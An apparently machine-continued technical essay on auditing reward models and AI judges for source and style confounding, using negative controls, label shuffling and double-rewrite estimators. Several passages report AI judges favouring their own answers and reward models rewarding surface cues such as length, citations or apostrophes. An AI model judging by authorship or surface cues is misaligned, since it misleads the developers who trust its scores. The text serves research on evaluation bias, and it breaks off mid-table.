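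Telling the judges which model had made a selection did change their scores. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had scored within 0.25 points of them, then labelled the sources either correctly or incorrectly. Judges gave an average of 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. Reward models are never given such labels, but an AI judge that supplies preference data might be, and hiding them has no downside.

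### Too little overlap

None of these estimators can supply comparisons that are missing from the data, as they are in EmoPrefer V1 and Dolci Think DPO. The problem is less obvious in Kireyev's logs, where Llama-2-13b refused 68% of risky requests, and for nearly half of them the estimated probability of refusal was above 0.9. The doubly robust estimate of the effect was −24.5 points, with an interval 23 points wide. Dropping the requests with probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9 changed the estimate to −18.0. This trimming is often sensible, but it changes the estimand, since the result no longer covers the requests that the model almost always refuses.

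A common warning sign is a low effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each response. In the headers example, the 100 responses with headers have an effective size of 64, because B's 20 carry half the weight. The measure can miss serious problems, however. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to predict how several versions of a chatbot would perform by reweighting the logged responses of one version. After they had smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was above 80% of the data, yet the method ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time. The logged responses rarely resembled what the other versions typically wrote, and no weighting could change that.

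Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked the versions correctly 94% of the time. A doubly robust combination of old and new responses did no better. Likewise, if source B rarely uses headers, an auditor with access to the sources should sample more of B's responses until enough have headers, rather than give very large weights to the few that already do.

### Selecting responses by their labels

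An auditor who studies only the chosen responses, assuming they are all good, introduces collider bias, because style and quality both influence the label. Suppose that half of 1,000 responses have headers and half are correct, independently, and that judges like both.

| Response | Number | Share chosen | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with headers | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Correct, no headers | 250 | 60% | 150 |
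| Wrong, with headers | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Wrong, no headers | 250 | 20% | 50 |

Among the chosen responses, 67% of those with headers are correct, compared with 75% of those without, because a wrong answer often needed headers to win. If a reward model gives two points for correctness and ignores headers, the chosen responses with headers will score 0.17 points lower on average than those without. The auditor would conclude that the model penalizes headers. The rejected responses show the same false penalty, even though average scores in the full dataset are the same with or without headers.

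Epidemiologists face this problem in case-control studies, which compare the pasts of people with and without a disease. Liu, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference via Propensity Scores for Case–Control Studies*, warn that matching the sick to the healthy does not itself remove confounding and can add selection bias. They estimate the propensity score from the healthy participants alone, which works if those participants represent the whole population, as they nearly do when the disease is rare. Rejected responses don't represent the whole preference dataset because they make up half of it, so the auditor should fit the propensity score to all the responses. Someone who pays for extra expert ratings of surprising losses can still use them by weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection.

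Matching responses on the reward model's own score is a mistake because it hides any favouritism in that score. If the model adds 0.5 points for source A's style, pairing responses from A and B with equal scores will match A's weaker answers with B's better ones, and the gap in reward will be zero by construction. Chae and colleagues could match on a judge's earlier scores because they wanted to isolate the effect of a label added afterwards. To detect favouritism already in the scores, the auditor needs a measure of quality from outside the reward model.

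## Negative controls that show leftover confounding

In the last section's example, matching on correctness left source A's responses half a point ahead of source B's, perhaps because of unmeasured differences in quality. An auditor can look for such leftover confounding with a negative control, which repeats the same analysis in a case where the true effect has to be zero. If the analysis still finds an effect, it has a problem that may distort the main estimate too.

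### Control outcomes and control exposures

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment without the active ingredient to check that nothing happens. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen brought this practice to observational studies in epidemiology in 2010.

A negative control outcome is one that the exposure under study cannot affect. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives the example of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but the difference was almost the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. The vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

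A negative control exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome under study. A father's smoking, for instance, has little direct effect on a fetus, but it is associated with many of the same family circumstances as the mother's smoking. If birth weight were equally low whichever parent smoked, family circumstances would be a more likely explanation than tobacco.

Using either control requires assuming that the true effect is zero and that the control shares the confounding the researcher is worried about. To check whether headers influence annotators, an auditor could look for a feature that varies with the response source as headers do but that annotators never notice.

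These assumptions can fail unnoticed. *Negative controls*, a methods paper, warns that a non-zero result may come from measurement error or sample selection, and that a zero may come from two biases cancelling out. For example, if A's better answers raise its scores and harder prompts lower them, the two effects can cancel and leave the control at zero. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore recommends writing down the suspected bias and its expected direction in advance. Economists and political scientists call similar checks placebo tests, but *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that they don't all use the term in the same way.

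### Source labels shuffled within prompts

The simplest control is to repeatedly shuffle the source labels at random among the responses to each prompt, rerunning the analysis each time. The shuffled labels carry no information about who wrote each response, so the source effect should average zero. The EmoPrefer source probe passed such a test.

If the score gap between sources A and B still averages something other than zero after the auditor shuffles the source labels, the analysis has a fault. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and A wrote three of the four responses to each easy prompt but only one of the four to each hard one, with B writing the rest. Responses to easy prompts score one point higher, and the source has no effect. A's average is then 0.5 above B's. Shuffling labels within each prompt keeps the number of responses from each source on that prompt, so the shuffled gap also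 averages 0.5, and the auditor can see that the mix of prompts is responsible. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset would bring the average gap to zero and make the original 0.5 look like an effect of the source.

Shuffling labels also shows how much a result can vary by chance. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones in a model's hidden states, then tested whether it could also tell real citations from invented ones. Its AUROC was 0.434, where guessing gives 0.5. Twenty probes trained on shuffled labels scored from 0.398 to 0.625, and 30% of them were at least as far from 0.5 as the original. The usual formula misses this variation because it gives a standard error below 0.01 for 4,587 citations, which would make the original result highly significant in the wrong direction.

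Shuffled labels can't show whether an adjustment has removed confounding, because shuffling removes it too. Wyss, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures*, propose an artificial exposure that preserves the confounding. In the earlier headers example, A used headers in 80% of its responses and B in 20%. Among the responses without headers, the auditor assigns a meaningless mark at random, with a probability of 80% for each of A's 20 responses and 20% for each of B's 80. On average, 16 responses from each source get the mark. The mean reward in this group is 2.0 for A's responses and 1.0 for B's, so the marked responses average 1.50 and the unmarked ones 1.06.

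The mark had no effect, so this gap of 0.44 is entirely due to confounding. A sound adjustment method should reduce it to zero, and stratifying by source does. This check can only detect poor adjustment for confounders that the auditor has measured, because the probabilities depend on nothing else.

### One source compared with itself

Another control runs the complete comparison on two batches of A's responses to the same prompts, as if they came from different sources. Software companies call this an A/A test. The gap between the batches should be zero apart from sampling error. Unlike shuffling, this test also checks how the responses were collected. If the first batch scores 0.2 higher, the developer may have updated the model between batches, or one batch may have had a tighter length limit.

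Existing datasets contain single-source pairs too, including the later turns of PRISM and all of Community Alignment. The scorer from the first section, which uses only the source of a response, is correct on 70% of pairs that compare A with B and 50% of pairs in which both responses come from A. For a real reward model, a similar drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of reliance on authorship, because responses from a single source are probably also closer in quality.

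A more specific test uses the source classifier. In each pair where A wrote both responses, the auditor finds the one that the classifier rates as more typical of A and counts how often the reward model scores it higher. If the reward model doesn't favor A's style, the figure should be about 50% among equally good responses. A higher figure could mean that the model rewards resemblance to A, or that A's more typical responses are better in some way the auditor didn't measure.

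A single model can also be more than one source. In the first turn of Community Alignment, for example, the model writes one of the four responses without the diversity prompt. If annotators picked that response much more or less than 25% of the time, the difference in instructions would be the likely reason.

### The same responses under another prompt

A third control attaches both responses to a prompt that neither was written for. For example, two soup recipes are equally useless as answers to a question about tax law, so a reward model that scored only how well a response answers its prompt should give them about the same score.

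A preference that survives the swap does not depend on the prompt, but it may reflect fluency as well as authorship. Suppose A's response leads by 1.2 points under its own prompt: 0.6 because it answers the question better, 0.4 because it is more fluent, and 0.2 because of A's style. Under the wrong prompt it leads by 0.6, and only a third of that is the authorship effect. To separate fluency from authorship, the auditor could have people rate the writing without seeing any prompt, then compare pairs of responses rated equally well written.

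A gap of zero is not conclusive either, because the reward model may give every irrelevant response the same very low score, which would hide a preference that operates under normal prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescore responses under wrong prompts, a generic instruction and paraphrases of the original prompt. They report how far scores fall under the wrong prompts, which shows whether the reward model responds to the mismatch. The auditor also needs the gap between the two responses, because A's lead is unchanged if both lose three points.

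In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took response pairs from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The reward gaps between responses still centred on their original values.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a related result for reward models that score worked solutions. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution. Neither finding is necessarily a sign of bias, because a solution often reveals what the question was, and an algebra mistake is a mistake whatever the question.

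### Splitting the reward in two

Mao and colleagues went on to divide each gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. As Mao and colleagues put it on a conference slide, the prompt-free part is what the reward model would prefer if it did not know the prompt. Write Δr(x) for the gap between two responses under prompt x. The prompt-free gap f is the number that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(Δr(x) − f) = 1/2,

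and the prompt-related gap is Δr(x) − f. The left side falls steadily as f rises, so a computer can find f by repeatedly halving an interval. If three prompts are equally likely and give gaps of 2, 1 and 0, then f is 1. Under the first prompt, half of the gap of 2 is prompt-free.

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. This matters for an auditor because a response can make its own prompt obvious. If only one prompt could plausibly have led to a pair, that prompt gets all the weight and the entire gap counts as prompt-free, even if one response won because it was correct. Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap "prejudice", which is too strong a word for cases like this.

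They used the split to choose training data. At each step, the reward model trains on pairs whose prompt-free gap (chosen minus rejected) is small or negative. The other pairs return to the pool and can be considered again a limited number of times. The table shows average scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward model accuracy. SHP is a public preference dataset, and RLHFlow is a larger collection.

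| Training data and base model | Ordinary training | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer response chosen in 80% of pairs (Llama 3.2 1B) | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with added reversed pairs (Llama 3.2 1B) | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| RLHFlow sample (Llama 3 8B) | 72% | 82% |
| RLHFlow sample (Mistral 7B) | 66% | 75% |

In the first experiment, Mao and colleagues planted a length bias in the data. Ordinary training quickly raised the prompt-free gap on pairs where the longer response had won and lowered it on the others, so the prompt-free part had picked up the bias. In the second, they added copies of pairs with the label reversed and a line in the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever justified the reversal. Prioritising almost restored the 52.0% that ordinary training reached without the reversed pairs.

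On the RLHFlow data, the method also beat RRM, a competing method that adds artificial combinations of prompts and responses (77% and 70%). These gains show that the prompt-free gap is useful for selecting data. None of the experiments isolates authorship. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that reward may not divide neatly into a sum of two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

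### A mark that annotators cannot see

The detectors described earlier identified GPT's writing partly by its curly quotation marks. Few annotators would notice whether an apostrophe is curly or straight, and hardly any would choose a response because of it. Apostrophe style is therefore a good negative control exposure, since it correlates with the source but should have no effect on the label.

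Suppose source A uses curly apostrophes in 90% of its responses and source B in 10%, and A wins 70% of the pairs whichever apostrophes they contain. When only one response has curly apostrophes, it wins about 70% of the time, which shows how large an association the source can create by itself. The auditor then keeps only the pairs in which both responses are equally correct. If correctness explained all of A's advantage, the response with curly apostrophes should now win half the time. If it wins 60%, something else about the sources still affects the labels, perhaps a style annotators like or a part of quality the correctness check misses.

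This control is not valid for labels from an AI judge, which can distinguish curly apostrophes from straight ones. It can also fail with human labelers if curly apostrophes indicate something else about the response, such as that it is prose rather than code.

A reward model's input includes the apostrophe characters, so a correlation between apostrophes and reward could be either confounding or a real effect of the apostrophe on the score. The auditor can tell which by replacing every curly apostrophe with a straight one and scoring the response again. The score should not change. If source A's scores fall, the reward model is giving credit for a mark that annotators could not have been rewarding, probably because it learned that the mark identifies a source that often wins.

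The base model or a general penalty for edited text could also cause the effect. Making the opposite edit to B's responses helps to tell these apart. If curly apostrophes raise B's scores too, the reward model is rewarding the mark itself. If both edits lower the score, it is penalising the mixture of A's and B's habits. A result of zero rules out only the apostrophe, since the reward model may still detect A's authorship from vocabulary.

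### Rules that ignore the content

Benchmark designers use negative controls to check that a high score requires judgement. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether AI judges give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. In one task the judge picks the more relevant of two passages, and in another it picks the response that people preferred. The negative controls were three rules that use no judgement.

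| Rule | Passages | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pick the longer | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Pick the one that shares more words with the query | 54.0% | not reported |

The word-overlap result rests on 252 comparisons, with an interval from 47.8% to 60.0%, so a modest shortcut could remain.

The first version of the benchmark always put the right answer first, so a judge that always picked the first candidate got a perfect score. Annotators had also chosen the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons, and Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected this by discarding some of the pairs that the longer response had won. They initially used the vote margin to choose which pairs to discard. That balanced the lengths, but annotators were then unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge good at close calls would have appeared to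 have a length bias. The final version matches the two groups on votes as well.

A score well below 50% is as much a warning as one well above it. At one stage, the wrong passages were chosen to share as many words as possible with the query, so picking the passage with less overlap found the right answer far more often than chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting model scores on a benchmark first "report what nothing scores on it".

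None of their three rules picks the source with the better overall record. Such a rule might well beat 50%, as it does on EmoPrefer, because the preferred responses come from votes on answers by different language models.

### When a placebo resembles the main result

A recent dispute about scientists' productivity shows how a control can be misread. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends an earlier finding by the same group that scientists write more papers after they start using language models. The group had dated each scientist's start from the first abstract that a detector flagged as machine-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that meaningless flags produced a similar rise. By definition, the month before a scientist's first flag contains no flagged paper, so output that month tends to be low and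 later months look better by comparison. If flags fall on a share p of papers, the artificial rise is −ln(1 − p) on a logarithmic scale. When p is 14.7%, the rise is 0.16, or about 17%.

Kusumegi and colleagues accept that this happens but deny that a similar placebo result proves the real effect is zero. Random flags are more likely to fall in months when an author writes many papers. If language models do raise output, many of the flags will fall just after authors adopt the models, and the placebo will pick up part of the real effect. Real adopters were over-represented by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 among the authors the placebo counted as adopters.

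The size of the artificial rise depends on how often the flag fires, so they also made the random flag fire at the detector's rate. The detector's rise then exceeded the random flag's by 0.12 with a lenient threshold and 0.18 with a strict one. They do not claim the remaining association is causal.

The same mistake is easy to make with preference data. Suppose headers add 0.5 to the reward and nothing else about the source matters, including its apostrophes. If source A always uses headers and curly apostrophes and source B uses neither, responses with headers and responses with curly apostrophes both score 0.5 higher. An auditor who treated the apostrophe as a placebo might conclude that headers have no effect, even though they cause the whole gap.

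Subtracting the placebo's result from the main one doesn't solve this. If A uses headers in 80% of its responses and B in 20%, the gap is still 0.5 for headers and 0.3 for apostrophes. Subtracting gives 0.2, which is less than half the true effect. Using a control to correct an estimate therefore requires stronger assumptions than using it to detect bias. The confounding must affect both comparisons equally, and the control's result must not include any of the effect under study.

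### Controls on reward models so far

No published study appears to have used formal negative controls, with their assumptions stated, to test an ordinary reward model for source confounding. The closest is Naboulsi's preregistered placebo test for a small preference model. The model's only inputs are four surface features of a response's citations, such as their number and format. It was trained on responses by Tülu 3 models to distinguish post-trained models from base models, which have had no instruction or preference training, and then tested on pairs of OLMo 2 responses.

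The placebo compared responses from two later stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Naboulsi expected no preference between them. The table shows how often the preference model favoured the response from the later stage.

| Pairs included | Base against post-trained | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.78% | 64.71% |
| Numbers of citations within one of each other | 78.76% | 58.08% |
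| Equal numbers of citations | 51.55% | 50.35% |

The placebo failed because its true effect was not zero. Responses from the DPO stage averaged 1.33 citations, compared with 0.76 after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference model rewards citations. Restricting the comparison to pairs that differed by at most one citation, as planned, didn't fix this because a response with one citation could still be compared with a response that had none. The placebo came out at about 50% only when both responses had the same number of citations, a restriction Naboulsi added after seeing the data.

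Naboulsi concludes that the preference for post-trained models is almost entirely a preference for more citations. However, the 51.55% win rate is close to even because 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, each counted as half a win. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model favoured the post-trained response 38 times. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so features other than the number of citations probably matter in the few pairs where those features differ.

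## Rewriting responses to measure the effect of style

An auditor can avoid searching for matched responses by rewriting one of source A's answers in another style, keeping the content the same, and scoring both versions. However, the rewriter is usually a language model, and it seldom changes only what it was told to change.

### What one rewrite gets wrong

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o edit film reviews, forum answers and chatbot responses, with instructions such as to make a text longer without changing anything else, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling and tidied the layout. One forum answer, on the history of shooter games, was written in careless lower case, and GPT-4o's longer version was polished. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.117 and the longer version 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened the longer version again, the score fell only to 0.147, so length seems to account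 for less than 0.01 of the gain, and polish for most of the rest.

Rewriting a response also polishes it, so comparing an original with a single rewrite mixes the effect of polish with the effect of style. Suppose polish adds 0.2 points to the score. The comparison then overstates the effect of A's style by 0.2 when the rewrite adds that style to a plain response, and understates it by 0.2 when the rewrite removes it. The two errors cancel in a balanced dataset, but only if both sources' originals are equally untidy.

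Some newer work still relies on single rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on training reward models, neutralises the formatting, length and tone of the chosen response and leaves the rejected one unchanged. It measures sensitivity by the absolute change in the chosen response's lead and by whether the rejected response now wins. If the rewrite also corrects typos in the original, that improvement can offset the loss of an attractive style, and the lead may hardly change even though the reward model responds strongly to style.

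### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues compare two rewrites of a response. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), reverses the attribute under study in the first rewrite and restores it in the second. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both are polished.

Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. For responses that originally have the attribute,

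effect = average of r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

For responses that originally lack it,

effect = average of r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Statisticians call these the average treatment effects on the treated and on the untreated. The effect over all responses is the average of the two, weighted by group size. If 30% of responses have the attribute, and the effect is 0.2 for those and 0.6 for the rest, the overall effect is 0.48. None of these formulas includes the score of the original response.

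In a hypothetical example, a reward model adds 0.5 to a response's score for A's style and subtracts 0.4 for typos. The rewriter removes the typos and makes the response more fluent, and the model adds 0.2 for the fluency.

| Version | Content | A's style | Typos | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's original | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Rewritten in B's style | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
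| Rewritten back in A's style | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

An auditor sees only the last column. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that A's style lowers the score by 0.1 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5, the true bonus.

### Why the errors cancel, and when they do not

The proof divides the features of a response into the attribute itself, features that the rewriter never touches (such as the topic) and features that it may change by accident (such as spelling). It needs two assumptions. One is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter is working. The other is additivity, meaning that the reward is a sum of two parts:

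r = g(attribute, untouched features) + h(accidentally changed features).

Take a response that has the attribute, and write z for its untouched features. Let e₁ be the accidental features of the first rewrite and e₂ those of the second. The difference between the two scores is

[g(1, z) + h(e₂)] − [g(0, z) + h(e₁)].

Since e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution, h(e₁) and h(e₂) are equal on average and cancel, leaving g(1, z) − g(0, z), the effect of the attribute. They may not cancel for a single response, so the result for one response can be misleading. Large samples are affordable, however, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

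The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes different mistakes in different directions. Reber and colleagues publish a sample of their rewrites, including one in which GPT-4o had to make a positive response negative. The original listed what a criminal justice degree can provide. The rewrite presented the list as things the degree cannot provide, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version also changed the facts. Recovering the original meaning and score therefore doesn't show that the first rewrite changed only the intended attribute.

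Testing each direction separately can expose some of these problems. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a language model to propose behaviours that a reward model might reward. It tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, proposals from the most successful version raised the score in 65% of additions and lowered it in 59% of removals, and 48% passed both tests. Additions succeeded more often than removals in 21 of 24 such comparisons across three reward models. Removing a behaviour may be harder than adding one, but polish would produce the same asymmetry, because it raises the score whether the rewrite adds or removes the behaviour. This makes the addition test easier to pass and the removal test harder, so requiring both gives some protection.

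### Tests with a known answer

To check RATE against a known effect, Reber and colleagues misspelled words in film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should have almost no effect on its score from FsfairX, whereas typos lower it. They publish the scores of two reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, 30% of words misspelled | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
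| Begins with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

For these two reviews, the naive comparison of originals gives an effect of −2.4 for an initial vowel. Single rewrites give −2.0 for the first review and zero for the second, an average of −1.0. RATE gives zero and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Over the full dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

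In a second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because a review's length should have little effect on its sentiment score. They resampled about 9,000 reviews to make length increasingly correlated with sentiment, raising the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowering it from 50% to zero among negative ones. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

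An auditor can run a similar check even when the true effect is unknown. Reber and colleagues did this when estimating the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 responses and varying how often the helpful ones were also complex. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the RATE estimate stayed nearly constant. In a study of sources, the auditor could vary how often A's responses are longer or untidier than B's. If the estimated style effect changes substantially, the rewriting errors are probably not cancelling out, unless style matters more in some kinds of response.

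The choice of method also changes conclusions about real reward models. Naive comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The technology company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. Measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than in the naive comparison, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues even suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

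### From one source's style to another's

No published study seems to have applied the double rewrite to a source's overall style, but the method can be used for this too. The auditor rewrites each of A's answers in B's style and then back into A's, does the reverse for B's answers, and compares only the rewritten versions.

The rewriting instruction needs to define "A's style", because the definition determines what the rewriter changes. A list of habits, such as headings, dashes and opening phrases, is easy to inspect but will miss some of what distinguishes A. Sample responses by A convey more of the style, but the rewriter may copy their content too.

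The same third model should do all the rewriting. If B rewrote A's answer and A rewrote the result, each model could presumably produce its own style best, but A might also correct a mistake or add a fact, and the gain would count as an effect of style. The errors would then depend on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks the first assumption.

Next the auditor checks that every version makes the same claims. For mathematics, the auditor compares the final answer and the steps, and for code, runs the same tests. For prose, a person or an unrelated model can list the claims in each version without knowing its intended style. The auditor has to check the middle versions too, because of errors like the one in the criminal justice example. People should also rate a sample for clarity, since a style that is easier to follow may deserve a higher score.

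A source classifier can then test whether the rewriting changed the apparent authorship. Suppose a classifier trained on the originals estimates the log-odds that A rather than B wrote each text, averaging +3 for A's originals and −3 for B's. If the rewrites in A's style average +1 and those in B's style average −1, the gap between them is a third of the gap between the originals. A reward gap of 0.15 between the two sets of rewrites would then suggest an effect of 0.45 for the full gap, if the reward rises in proportion to the log-odds. That proportionality is a guess, so an audit should report 0.15 as the measurement. If both sets of rewrites have the same average log-odds, the rewriting has failed, and a reward gap of zero is no evidence that the reward model is impartial.

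The last step is to compare the rewards separately for A's and B's answers and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. Suppose A's originals lead B's by 1.1 points, as in the earlier matching example, and the style effect is 0.3. The remaining 0.8 points may come from quality, from typos in B's originals, or from parts of A's style that the rewriter didn't change.

### Two fingerprints in every rewrite

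Every rewrite contains traces of the rewriter's own style. If the reward model adds or subtracts a fixed amount for that style, the amount cancels because it affects both versions. The effect of any remaining traces of the original author also cancels, so RATE can underestimate the effect of the author's style. Suppose 0.2 of the 0.5-point bonus for A's style depends on A's choice of words, and the rewriter keeps most of those words. Both versions of A's answer then receive the 0.2, and RATE estimates an effect of only 0.3. This underestimate is likely, because classifiers can still identify the source of paraphrased text well above chance.

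To check whether rewriting removes signs of the source, the auditor can rewrite A's and B's answers in the same style and train a new classifier to tell which source wrote each original. If its accuracy is well above chance, the rewrites still contain signs of the source, although these may be differences in content.

The additivity assumption is harder to defend for authorship than for typos, because a reward model may recognise A only when several habits occur together. Suppose it gives the 0.5 points only to responses that have both A's headings and A's stock phrases, and the rewriter restores the headings but substitutes its own phrases. Neither version gets the bonus, so RATE measures no effect. Yet a policy that learned to imitate A completely would gain 0.5 points. Fein and colleagues suspect that the components of style combine non-linearly, so this may well happen in practice.

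RATE can also overestimate an effect. If headings raise the reward by 0.5 points in clean text but only 0.1 in text full of typos, RATE will estimate 0.5 even when the originals are full of typos, because it measures the effect after the rewriter has corrected them.

Each original and its second rewrite should have the same style and content, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of the rewriter's accidental changes. Reber and colleagues found a visible gap when they rewrote chatbot responses for sentiment. If the gap is 0.6 points and the estimated style effect is 0.3, the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the two effects simply add. The auditor can also repeat the experiment with a rewriter from another model family. If the two estimates differ, at least one rewriter is affecting the result, though matching estimates could still reflect a fault that both rewriters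 share.

### Amplifying one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to study single features of style. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to amplify one feature, and then rewrote that version to tone the feature down again. The last two versions formed the test pair. The features were length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user). Four reward models, three AI judges and a majority of three people chose between the versions. Two measures summarise the results:

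skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the amplified version,

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all the features. Models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, a mild preference that fits the doubts about length bias raised in RATE. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. The AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

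A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them often. If it prefers the amplified version in 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the other 50, the skews are equal but miscalibration is 100%. Low miscalibration can also be misleading. The reward models and people disagreed about lists only 15% of the time, but both nearly always chose the list. Two judges who each choose the list in 90% of pairs, independently of each other, disagree only 18% of the time, so the 15% figure is weak evidence that the reward models can tell where a list is useful.

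Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions of every answer, differences between sources cannot explain these correlations.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot measure favouritism towards a source, but it can help explain a source's lead. Suppose controlled pairs show that a list adds 0.4 points, and source A uses lists in 80% of its responses and source B in 30%. Lists then account for about 0.2 points of A's lead, if their effect is the same in both sources' responses. This calculation omits any habits that were not tested. The experiment was also small and used only single questions in English, so its results are a rough guide to a feature's effect elsewhere.

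### Reward models whose accuracy survives paraphrasing

If reward models relied heavily on wording, their accuracy should change when the responses are paraphrased. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found almost no change. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the answer that suits a particular user. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each of 2,830 questions, one following a list of what the user wanted and the other avoiding it. Qwen2.5-32B then paraphrased every answer, and six reward models judged both the originals and the paraphrases.

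| Reward model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 1B | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork V2 3B | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2 7B | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2 20B | 59.7% | 60.0% |

Paraphrasing changes accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the exact wording of Gemini's answers contributes little to these models' accuracy on the benchmark. For three of the six models, however, accuracy before paraphrasing differs by five points or more from the average in the benchmark's main results. Ma and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy, which is more than twice as large as any change from paraphrasing.

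They conclude more broadly that the reward models do not depend on superficial cues. They base this partly on the finding that chosen and rejected answers shared fewer words after paraphrasing, which they take as a sign that the template fingerprint had gone. But the cues separating chosen from rejected answers could remain even if the answers share fewer words. In the original pairs, classifiers given only function words, or only measures such as sentence length and punctuation, identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. That is about as accurate as the reward models, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own labels. Running the classifiers again on the paraphrases would show whether the cues had survived.

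Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many individual choices change. If paraphrasing turned 10% of a model's choices from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, even though 19% of the choices had changed. An auditor should therefore count the reversals as well.

The test cannot rule out source confounding. Both answers in a pair come from the same source, so any bonus for Gemini's answers or Qwen's paraphrases would apply to both. To test whether the reward model favours source A over source B, the auditor would need pairs with one answer from each. A third model would paraphrase both answers, and the auditor would measure how much A's lead in reward shrinks, especially where the two answers are equally correct.

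### Disguising authorship from AI judges

Experiments on AI judges come closer to that design, because the judge compares its own answer with another model's. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 4,200 words. Each answer had an option and a short reason, and exactly one answer in each pair was right. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

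They focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In these pairs, recognizing an answer as the judge's own and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63. After another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the five main judges became more likely to choose the correct rival answer. The table shows the results for four additional judges. Recognition is the share of cases in which the judge correctly identified its own answer.

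| Judge | Chooses correct rival: before | After | Recognition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
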